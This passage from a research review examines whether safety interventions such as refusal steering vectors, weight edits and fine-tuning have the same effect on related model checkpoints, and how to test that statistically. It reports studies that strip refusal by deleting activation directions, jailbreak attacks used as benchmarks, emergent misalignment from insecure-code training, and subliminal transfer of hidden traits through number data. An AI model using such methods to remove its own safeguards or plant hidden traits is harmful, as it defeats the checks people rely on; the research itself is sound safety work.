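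The measure is therefore useful for choosing among several sources for one target. Picking the source with the lowest divergence raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, about half of the possible gain, since picking the best source in each case would have given 80%. But a developer who extrapolates a safety result usually has one tested checkpoint and several untested ones, so they need to compare targets. For refusal, the evidence that the measure can do this is weak.

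Transferring a refusal vector also saves little work. The researchers could build a vector directly in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it recovered 97% of the effect of the target's full version. In a matching comparison, the transferred vector recovered 103%. A successful transfer is useful mainly as evidence that the two models' refusal mechanisms correspond. For other interventions, transfer can save labelling. One example is the direction that scores exam answers, because unlabelled answers were not enough to find it in the target.

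### Carried vectors that failed the specificity test

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found that vectors carried from one model to another had large but nonspecific effects. The experiment used four small instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) that Syed had fine-tuned on insecure code. After this fine-tuning, the models often put code into answers that didn't call for it.

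For each model, Syed obtained a vector for the unwanted behaviour by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned version's. Syed then used ridge regression to map the vector to each of the other models and subtracted the mapped vector from their activations. To test whether this made them produce less code, Syed counted how many of 115 responses contained code.

Six of the twelve vectors carried over from another model reduced the number of code-containing responses by between 13 and 46, and the other six reduced it by at most one. Some of the first six score very well on recovery, which is the carried vector's reduction as a percentage of the reduction from the model's own vector. Gemma's vector eliminated 43 of Qwen's code-containing responses and Qwen's own vector eliminated 38, a recovery of 113%.

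But in all six cases, a random vector of the same length produced at least half the carried vector's reduction. In five of them, so did a vector at right angles to the carried one. Syed describes the controls as performing comparably, although the paper reports only whether each one reached half the carried vector's reduction. The reductions are real, but they are poor evidence that the models share a direction for this behaviour.

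The choice of models probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because Armstrong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, though without the insecure-code training. The two smallest recovered 97% and 102% as targets. The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to fit the map | 5,400 questions, plus up to 512 harmful and harmless prompts | The 115 test prompts |
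| Layer | Middle, for all but one target | Final |
| Steering applied to | Every token | The last token of the prompt |
| Desired change | More refusals of harmless prompts | Fewer responses containing code |
| Effect of random vectors | At most 1% of the native effect | At least half of the carried vector's effect |

The carried vectors may have missed the right direction because the maps' training data had poor coverage. Syed's vector represents the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, but the paper says the maps came from "aligned activations". That probably means the original models' activations, and if so, the training data contained no examples of the change the maps had to translate. Maps are also hard to fit at the final layer with few prompts. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, maps fitted on 600 prompts explained 27% of the variation at middle depth but only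 3% at the final layer.

Poor coverage doesn't explain why random vectors worked. The behaviour being measured may explain it, because pushing activations far from their usual values could easily stop a model from adding code but is unlikely to make it refuse a harmless request by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested removing a behaviour, and random directions again had almost no effect. But they deleted only the part of the activations along the chosen direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction accounts for a tiny part of the activations, so deleting it hardly disturbs the model. Syed instead subtracted a vector of fixed length, which disturbs the activations even when its direction is irrelevant.

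The length of the vectors may matter even more. Syed also steered each model with its own vector. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors of the same length as the model's own vector changed at most 2 of the 115 responses, but random vectors matched to the carried vectors had large effects. Most likely, the carried vectors were longer or Syed applied them at a higher strength, which made the matched random vectors stronger too. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every vector to the typical size of the target's activations. Repeating Syed's experiment with scaled vectors, and adding activations from the fine-tuned models to the map's training data, would test both explanations.

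#### A random vector can succeed in one target and fail in another

Image generators provide further evidence that recovery is hard to interpret without controls. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, built safety vectors in language models and carried them to the components that process text in four image generators. They then measured how often each generator produced an unsafe image in response to 4,703 test prompts. These are the results for two of the generators with a vector from Llama 3.1 8B and a ridge map:

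| Unsafe images | Flux1-Schnell | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7% | 38.4% |
| Generator's own vector | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Carried vector | 11.0% | 17.1% |
| Random vector | 28.1% | 22.2% |

Only the Flux1-Schnell result is convincing evidence that the carried vector's direction mattered. In that model, the carried vector recovered 89% of the native effect, while the random vector recovered 12%. In Qwen-Image, the carried vector recovered 96%, but the random vector also recovered 73%.

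Poppi and colleagues fitted their maps on 27,000 texts, all harmless. Many were image captions, which resemble the test prompts, so harmless text may be sufficient if it is close enough to the task. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding that ordinary questions are not enough to transfer refusal well.

### Earlier results for related and unrelated models

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues reported successfully transferring vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger) between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's group trained their maps on data from each task, which should have given good coverage.

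They mainly used a nonlinear map, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) notes that their results with linear maps were mixed or negative. Armstrong and colleagues found little benefit from a nonlinear map. Fitted on the ordinary questions, it recovered 54% of refusal steering, the same as the linear map.

Bello and colleagues used linear maps to carry vectors between two sizes of one model, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For instruction-tuned models, they fitted the map on general text mixed with chat data, then used a carried vector to remove refusal of harmful requests. They report that it worked as well as a vector computed in the target model itself. With only 15 responses at each intervention strength, though, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.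 Their formula also adds the map's offset to the carried vector, although the offset should cancel. The vectors they applied may therefore have included a component unrelated to refusal.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a refusal direction in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps. Deleting this direction from LLaDA's activations almost eliminated its refusals, but deleting it from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a different architecture and writes one token after another, produced no measurable change.

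Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that safety representations depend on the architecture. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they don't describe learning a map between the models. Without one, a direction copied from one model to the other is effectively random. Two ordinary language models from separate training runs would probably have given the same result.

Similar representations can also be a safety risk. Angell and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026 that representational similarity between two models predicts which attacks work on both.

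#### Checkpoints from one training run

Copying a direction without a map makes more sense between checkpoints of the same run, because later checkpoints keep the unit numbering of earlier ones. Maruyama and Pace describe trying this with OLMo 3 7B in an exploratory write-up on LessWrong. They calculated a direction from harmless to harmful prompts at layer 15 in each of 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. They then used the directions from six of these checkpoints to steer the Instruct model.

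Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects on how often the Instruct model refused, while directions from any stage of post-training had much larger ones. This fits the directions' geometry, since they were closely aligned within post-training but shifted markedly between the base model and the first stage of fine-tuning. The shift could be little more than a change of coordinates, in which case a learned map might restore the effect of the pretraining directions. Post-training could instead have changed how the model represents harm, and Maruyama and Pace leave open which explanation is right.

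The evidence is preliminary, and LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the post. The experiment also used directions for harmfulness but measured refusal, which a model may represent separately from harmfulness. The result is still a reason to be cautious about applying a vector from a base model to its post-trained descendants, even though the models share all of their pretraining.

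## Whether the same procedure has an equally large effect on similar models

Developers more often repeat a safety procedure on each model than reuse what it produced for another model. None of the studies considered here measured the similarity of many pairs of models and then tested whether the procedure's effects were closer in more similar pairs. But several applied one procedure to multiple models, some very closely related, and their results show how much the effects can differ.

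### One steering recipe on eleven models

Three of Armstrong and colleagues' models, each steered with its own refusal vector, differed eightfold in steering strength, from 0.1 to 0.8, which is the full range across their 11 models. At the chosen strengths, ten models refused between 50% and 100% of harmless prompts, while Mistral-7B never refused more than 20%. Because the strengths differed, these percentages don't measure how the models respond to the same strength.

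The best layer for the vector also varied. The researchers used the middle layer for ten models, but in Qwen2.5-72B a vector there caused no refusals at any of the five strengths they tried. A vector three quarters of the way through that model raised refusal to 100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B had both reached 100% with a vector at the middle layer, so anyone who tested the procedure on those two models and applied it unchanged to Qwen2.5-72B would have seen no effect. CKA averaged 0.87 within families, although the paper gives no figure for these pairs.

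Deleting the vector from a model's activations allows a fairer comparison, because there is no strength to choose. The table covers the three families with more than one usable model and leaves out Gemma-2-27B, whose answers all became repetitive after the deletion.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | After deleting one direction everywhere | After deleting a separate direction at each layer |
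|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 23% | 0% |

Whether a model's family helps predict the effect seems to depend on the version of the procedure. With one direction, the effect ranges from −36 points in Llama-3.1-8B to −95 in Gemma-2-9B, and it differs by 18 points on average between two models of the same family and by 35 between models of different families. With a separate direction at each layer, the average differences are 16 points within families and 15 across them, so knowing the family doesn't help. The first version happened to work much better on Gemma than on Llama, while the second removed nearly all refusal from most models.

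These averages come from eight models, with one run each and 64 prompts. Some of the remaining differences also reflect the models' starting points, since Qwen2.5-72B's refusal could fall by at most 64 points. Even so, a small change to the procedure changed which models responded similarly.

### The same change to the weights

*From Detection to Refusal* describes a safety edit that follows the same rule in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers identified attention heads that react to harmful words in a prompt, and heads and neurons that push a model's activations towards refusal. They then doubled the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head. In the full version of the edit, they also multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5.

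They then tested the models against several attacks, including ADV-LLM, which repeatedly retrains a language model to write more effective jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to ADV-LLM.

| Model | No edit | Heads only | Heads and neurons | Gain from the full edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 10% | 92% | 99% | 89 |
| Guanaco | 10% | 41% | 71% | 61 |
| Mistral | 9% | 48% | 68% | 59 |
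| Qwen2.5 | 3% | 12% | 43% | 40 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 19% | 29% | 21 |
| LLaMA3 | 14% | 89% | 27% | 13 |

Before the edit, the six models looked about equally vulnerable, giving safe responses to between 3% and 14% of the attacks. The full edit, to both heads and neurons, raised their rates of safe responses by 13 to 89 percentage points. Including the neurons helped five models but left LLaMA3's rate 62 points lower than editing the heads alone. A developer who had tested that extra step on the other five would have expected it to help LLaMA3 too, but it removed most of the gain from editing the heads.

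Models that respond similarly to an edit under one attack may respond differently under another. Against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each prompt, Mistral and Qwen3 both gained 47 points from the full edit. Against ADV-LLM, Mistral gained 59 points and Qwen3 gained only 21.

In another comparison, Syed fine-tuned four models on insecure code. Before the training, each model put code into 4 of its 115 answers to non-coding prompts. Afterwards, Qwen did so in 76 answers, Llama in 72, Ministral in 50 and Gemma in 43, increases of 63, 59, 40 and 34 percentage points.

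Part of this spread may come from differences in training rather than in the models' susceptibility, because memory limits led Syed to cap Gemma's training texts at half the length used for the others. The order of the top two is unreliable. When Syed had the trained models answer the same prompts again, Qwen's count fell to 70 and Llama's rose to 83. Gemma and Ministral, at 49 and 55, still gave clearly fewer answers with code. Syed trained each model only once for this comparison, so the experiment can't separate differences between models from differences between training runs.

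Some effects repeat almost exactly across models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. The original models never did so, even when the question was in Greek. After the same training, every model the researchers released reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The training taught this behaviour directly and brought it close to its maximum, which left the models little room to differ. Safety training may also have uniform effects on simple cases such as plain harmful requests. In *From Detection to Refusal*, five of the six models were already safe on 99% or 100% of those requests before any edit. But equal results on a test that nearly every model passes are weak evidence of how the models would compare on harder prompts.

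### The same training with another seed

Two training runs on the same starting model can also have different effects. To judge whether training affects two models differently, researchers therefore need to know how much the effect varies when they repeat the training on one model.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on their Greek test was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The low-scoring run was much worse at logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three runs reasoned in Greek equally reliably, so training had a stable effect on reasoning language even though its effect on accuracy varied by 7.7 points.

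If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between two average effects, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

n = 2 × (3.24σ / Δ)²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers estimated σ at 4.4 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs on each side, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. Their estimate of σ is also very rough, because it comes from three runs.

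Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the same kind of variation in safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and calculated the fraction it fulfilled.

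Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. Both models had the same parent, and therefore the same score before fine-tuning, so the gap of 9 percentage points is a difference in the effect of fine-tuning.

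The researchers picked this example because its gap was the largest of many. The gap also includes noise from sampling the answers, though with 440 prompts that noise has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points per score. A developer who trained only one of these models could still have drawn a noticeably different conclusion about how much the fine-tuning reduces safety. Chang and colleagues similarly found that models post-trained from one base model failed on nearly the same prompts, while their average failure rates still varied with the seed.

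Fraser and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why one dataset can affect two models differently. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers did far less damage to its safety, and one pass through the rewritten Dolly data even improved it slightly. If text does more damage the more it differs from what a model would write, the same dataset would harm some models less than others. The similarity between a model's own writing and the training data might then predict the effect better than the similarity between two models, but the researchers did not test this across models.

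### Branches that differ only in their last data

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared branches of a single pretraining run. The study took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens and continued its training in six ways, each with 500 million tokens from one source. One branch received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The branches shared about 99% of their pretraining.

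The researchers then gave all six branches the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, followed by direct preference optimization on a public set of preferences for helpful answers. In a separate experiment, they instead used reinforcement learning to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Neither the preference optimization nor the reinforcement learning targets safety, so any loss of refusal they cause is a side effect.

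| | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Points lost during preference optimization | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Points lost during training on arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability before the later training. Extrapolating from the web branch alone would have predicted that the safety branch would end at 56.0% after preference optimization, but it ended at 64.2%. The gap of 8.2 points between the two losses had a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds, so it isn't an accident of one run. A repeat with Pythia-1B gave losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points, although those branches started almost 5 points apart.

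The order of the data mattered as well as its content. The researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, putting the safety text first in one and last in the other. Averaged over the three sets of harmful requests, preference optimization lowered refusal by 36 points in the branch with safety text first and by 21 points in the branch with it last. Two checkpoints can therefore fork from the same run, train on the same data and still respond quite differently to later training.

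This result is evidence against relying on equal average scores, but not necessarily against relying on behavioural agreement in general. Comparing refusal rates prompt by prompt, with repeated sampling, might have revealed a difference between the branches before the later training began. An internal check, which projected the branches' activations onto a refusal direction, did not cleanly separate the two. Preference optimization moved the weights of both branches by about 0.17%, so it had not simply changed one more than the other. Both checks used a single seed.

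The difference shrinks when the final data make up a smaller share of the whole:

| Tokens before the branches split | Share added by the final 500 million | Gap in refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first gap is slightly larger than the 8.2 points above because this comparison includes prompts that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, a difference in the last 500 million probably matters little. But a final stage with 1% of 4 trillion tokens would contain 40 billion, and the experiment did not test a stage that large.

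The retained refusal did not clearly make the safety branch safer. That branch also refused more harmless requests, and WildGuard's ratings of how harmful the responses were differed at most weakly between the two branches. If the measure had been harmful output instead of refusal, the procedure might have seemed to affect both branches similarly.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) provides some evidence, from models other than OLMo and Pythia, that a procedure's effect can depend on earlier training. In that study, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters received safety training between pretraining and post-training. Attacks on them still had a low success rate after further fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. This is a reason to ask for a checkpoint's full training history before assuming that another round of post-training will affect it as it affected a sibling.

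### Compressed copies of a model

A quantised model is even more similar to the original than a branch is. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its calculations. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that models stored at 2 bits per weight are more vulnerable to unsafe requests than the same models at 4 or 8 bits. A safety result for a 4-bit copy may therefore not hold for a 2-bit copy.

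High overall agreement with the original can hide a change of this kind. Suppose the original model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and a compressed copy responds the same way to 970 of the 1,000. If the 30 changes are all from refusal to compliance, the copy fails on 130 prompts instead of 100. It agrees with the original on 97% of prompts but has 30% more failures. Prompts that the original only just refused are the most likely to change, because a small numerical error can turn those refusals into compliance.

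Many research results come from compressed models. Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest models in 4-bit form, and Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned 4-bit versions of theirs. Applying those results to the full-precision models is itself an extrapolation, though probably a small one.

### When a shared base model does predict the response

Shared lineage has predicted responses to training better in the case of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment:

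1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, and keep only output that doesn't mention the trait.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on those numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model sometimes names cats far more often after training on data that contains nothing about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this effect as long as the student and teacher shared a base model.

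Later experiments with unrelated models mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between Qwen and OLMo by training each model on numbers from the other. Qwen named each animal less often after training. OLMo's preference for dogs rose from 11.9% to 13.2% and for cats from 1.5% to 1.7%, while its preference for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The researchers concluded that the preferences did not transfer.

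The same pattern appears with a practical skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained two students on a Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions. The teacher could count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an untrained teacher.

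In these experiments, the same dataset had a large effect on one student and almost none on another, depending on each student's relationship to the model that wrote the data. This matters for extrapolating safety results because developers often train models on text written by other models. If a relative of checkpoint A wrote a safety dataset, part of the dataset's effect on A may not occur in an unrelated checkpoint B trained on the same text.

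A possible explanation is that the student learns something like a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes earlier evidence that adding a vector to the teacher's activations has nearly the same effect as the teacher's instruction, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Two models with the same base have nearly the same activation coordinates, so a vector can have the same meaning in both. In an unrelated model, the same pattern in the numbers might correspond to a different vector or to none.

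However, transfer can also occur without a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share initial weights, data order, pretraining corpus, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, whereas most earlier ones used post-trained models, which may partly explain the disagreement. The study also found that transfer can be stronger from one model to another than in the reverse direction. A similarity score such as CKA has the same value in both directions, so it could not predict this asymmetry.

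Sharing a base model is not always sufficient either. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model, and that Ministral showed no effect. The training method matters too. In *Beyond Owls*, training only the attention layers of both teacher and student raised the gain in letter counting from 16.8 to 32.5 points.

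Testing the student's base model directly helps to predict which traits will transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* added the teacher's vector for each trait to the activations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how strongly it induced that trait. Traits that the vector could not induce did not pass to students through the teacher-generated numbers. This quick measurement could therefore distinguish the traits that transferred from those that didn't, which lineage could not do because every student had the same base model as its teacher.

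## Checking a similarity measure and testing the new checkpoint

Researchers can check a similarity measure on models whose responses to an intervention they already know. If the measure is useful, models it scores as similar will respond similarly. Even a measure that passes this check will be wrong about some models, so anyone who needs to know the effect on a new checkpoint should also test the intervention on that checkpoint.

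### Checking the measure on known effects

The check has five steps:

1. Gather as many checkpoints as possible and measure the intervention's effect, D, on each, with the same prompts, settings and judge.
2. Fix every detail of the similarity measure, including its prompts and layer, and compute it for all pairs without looking at the effects.
3. Test whether |D_A − D_B| is smaller for pairs with higher similarity.
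4. Hold out one model at a time, predict its effect from the most similar remaining model, and record the error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with simple rivals: the lineage category alone, the difference in starting rates, and the gap in general capability.

Tieman and Markou's study of shared errors is a good example of steps 2 and 5. They used separate responses to compute similarity and to count errors, and they adjusted for both the average of each pair's accuracies and the gap between them. Without such an adjustment, a measure could seem to work only because it detects which models are equally capable.

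The simple rivals cost almost nothing to compute, so a measure that requires access to activations ought to predict better than they do. Eight models from which Armstrong and colleagues deleted a single refusal direction show how well lineage and starting rate do. Suppose a developer can tolerate a difference of 10 points between two models' effects:

| Rule for calling a pair similar | Pairs it selects | Selected pairs that differ by more than 10 points |
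|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs) | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| Same family | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Refusal rates within 5 points before the deletion | 11 | 7 (64%) |

Both rules do a little better than choosing pairs at random, but most of the pairs they select still miss the margin. A validation study should always report the percentage of selected pairs that miss the margin for its own measure, because the correlation over all pairs can be fairly high even when large errors are common among the pairs rated similar.

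Some of the misses in the table are probably due to chance. Each refusal rate comes from 64 prompts, so two models with the same true effect could easily differ by 10 points. Measuring each model's effect twice would show how often noise alone exceeds the margin, and no similarity measure can be expected to miss less often than that.

### Why 110 pairs are not 110 observations

Armstrong and colleagues studied 110 ordered pairs of models, but the pairs come from only 11 models, so they are not independent. Each model belongs to 20 pairs, ten as the source and ten as the target. If one target responds poorly to carried vectors, all ten pairs with that target have low recovery. The same problem affects |D_A − D_B|. The 11 models form 55 unordered pairs, and all 55 gaps are calculated from 11 effects, so one badly measured effect distorts ten gaps.

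*Dyadic Regression* (2019), a guide to analysing data on pairs such as trade between countries, warns that ignoring shared members typically makes standard errors too small. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the recovery from source i to target j is

y_ij = μ + s_i + t_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall average, s_i and t_j are independent contributions from the source and the target, and e_ij is specific to the pair. With M models, the variance of the average over all M(M − 1) ordered pairs is

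(σ_s² + σ_t²) / M + σ_e² / (M(M − 1))

Someone who treated the pairs as independent would instead divide all three variances by M(M − 1). If each variance is 1 and M is 11, the correct squared standard error is 0.191 and the naive one is 0.027, so the correct standard error is about 2.6 times as large. The first term shrinks only if more models are added.

Resampling whole models gives an interval that allows for this:

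1. Draw 11 models at random from the 11, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every pair among the drawn models, leaving out pairs of a model with itself. If A appears twice and B three times, the pair A–B counts six times.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as the average recovery or the correlation between similarity and |D_A − D_B|.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

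Armstrong and colleagues report intervals from resampling models and from resampling pairs, and those from resampling models are two to three times wider. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, the 54% recovery of refusal steering has an interval of 37% to 70% when they resample models and 47% to 59% when they resample pairs. For the direction that scores answers to ARC science questions, recovery was 16%. The interval from resampling pairs is 2% to 30%, which would suggest that some of the effect transfers, but the interval from resampling models is −23% to 46%, so the effect may not transfer at all.

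A formula can replace the resampling. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) treats all pairs that contain a given model as one cluster, adds up the variance estimates from every model's cluster, and subtracts the terms counted more than once.

Both methods assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful for siblings. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026) deals with a similar problem, where the members of the pairs depend on one another according to their location. A simple alternative for checkpoints is to resample whole families, or all the models built on one base model, together. Armstrong and colleagues' 11 models come from only five families, which is too few for this resampling to give a reliable interval. The 75 base models that Chang and colleagues trained for safety would make a much better test set if someone measured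 the effect of a further intervention on each.

### Choosing the layer or the measure afterwards

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this inflates the score even for unrelated activations. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

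They correct for this by including the search in the baseline. They shuffle one model's prompts, as in the baseline for a single CKA score, but then search all the layer pairs again and record the new maximum. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. They set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that 1 is still the maximum. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method and applies each shuffle to every layer of the second model at once, which preserves the relationships between layers. Gröger and colleagues found that, after this correction, the apparent tendency of larger models to become more alike largely disappeared for measures such as CKA but remained for the overlap of nearest neighbours.

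This correction does not account for choosing the layer that best predicts intervention effects. If a researcher tries five measures at 32 layers, about eight of the 160 combinations will pass a test at the 5% level even if none is related to the effects. To account for this, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the effects among the models, rerun the whole search, and see how often the best correlation is at least as high as the original one. The shuffle has to move effects between models, not between pairs, because shuffling pairs would destroy the dependence between pairs that share a model, which makes high correlations common.

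Holding out models is a more direct safeguard. The researcher chooses the measure and layer on one group of models, then reports how well that choice predicts effects in a separate group. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies this principle to steering vectors, picking a direction on one set of held-out examples and retesting it on a second. In its truthfulness experiment, however, the directions and tests all come from one dataset, TruthfulQA, so an apparent gain could come from matching that dataset. Similarly, a similarity measure may predict well for held-out models from the same family as those used to choose it, but fail on a new family. The held-out models should therefore be as distant from the others as the new checkpoint is from the tested ones.

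Removing models after seeing the results can bias a study too. Armstrong and colleagues chose the middle layer before any transfer experiment, but they decided to exclude Gemma-2-27B from the deletion results only after their main run. They report that including it lowered recovery from 82% to 75% when the map's training data contained harmful and harmless prompts, and that their conclusions did not change.

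### Controls for steering vectors

If the intervention is a steering vector, researchers should test unrelated vectors as specificity controls, both in the models used for validation and in the new checkpoint. An unrelated vector may produce part of the same effect, and similarity between two models' refusal mechanisms is unlikely to predict that part.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, examined what such controls can establish. They built a vector for Qwen3-14B that was meant to stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes, and compared it with 320 vectors from each of three families:

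- random directions;
- random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most;
- sign-randomised directions, which start from the same pairs of examples as the real vector but reverse a random selection of the differences before averaging them.

The researchers scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's output probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. This is a fairer comparison than using vectors of equal length, which can disturb a model to very different degrees. The real vector raised the researchers' score by 4.23.

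| Control | Standard deviation of its cosine similarity with the real vector | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the main eight dimensions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions are an easy control to beat, because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the real vector. They still produced 26.5% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 produced 73%. A carried vector that has more effect than random directions therefore points in a relevant direction, but it could still be far from the target's own vector.

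Sign-randomised directions have the opposite problem. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat the real vector were above 0.8. Those four probably worked because they were nearly the same vector, so their success is poor evidence that the real vector is nonspecific. It makes sense to use both kinds of control and report their cosine similarities with the real vector. Reversing the vector is another useful check. In this experiment it changed the score by −3.90, which a general disturbance would not explain.

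### Asking whether the new effect is close enough

In the earlier example, the intervention lowered checkpoint A's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 percentage points. A developer wants to know whether the effect on checkpoint B is within 5 points of that.

Testing B and finding no significant difference from A is not enough. If B grants 20 of 50 harmful requests without the intervention and 12 of another 50 with it, the estimated effect is −16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −34 to +2. That interval includes both A's −30 and zero, so the test is too small to distinguish between them.

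An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two effects differ by at least the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of −5 points or lower and the other to reject a difference of +5 points or higher. With a 5% error rate for each, both succeed when the 90% interval for D_B − D_A lies entirely between −5 and +5. If the interval lies entirely outside that range, the effects differ by more than the margin. If it crosses either limit, the test is inconclusive.

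Two scores can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be close enough to count as equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models' safety scores change when the models run inside software that lets them work in several steps. One such setup, ReAct, changed the scores significantly, but the change was reliably smaller than the equivalence margin of 2 points. The researchers chose that margin as the smallest difference they thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

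Researchers should choose the margin before the test, since otherwise they can pick one that the result meets. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points and also reports results for 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

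### How many prompts the test needs

Assume for now that A's effect is exactly −30 points. If B answers n independent prompts without the intervention and another n with it, and its true rates are also 40% and 10%, the variance of its estimated effect is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / n = 0.33 / n

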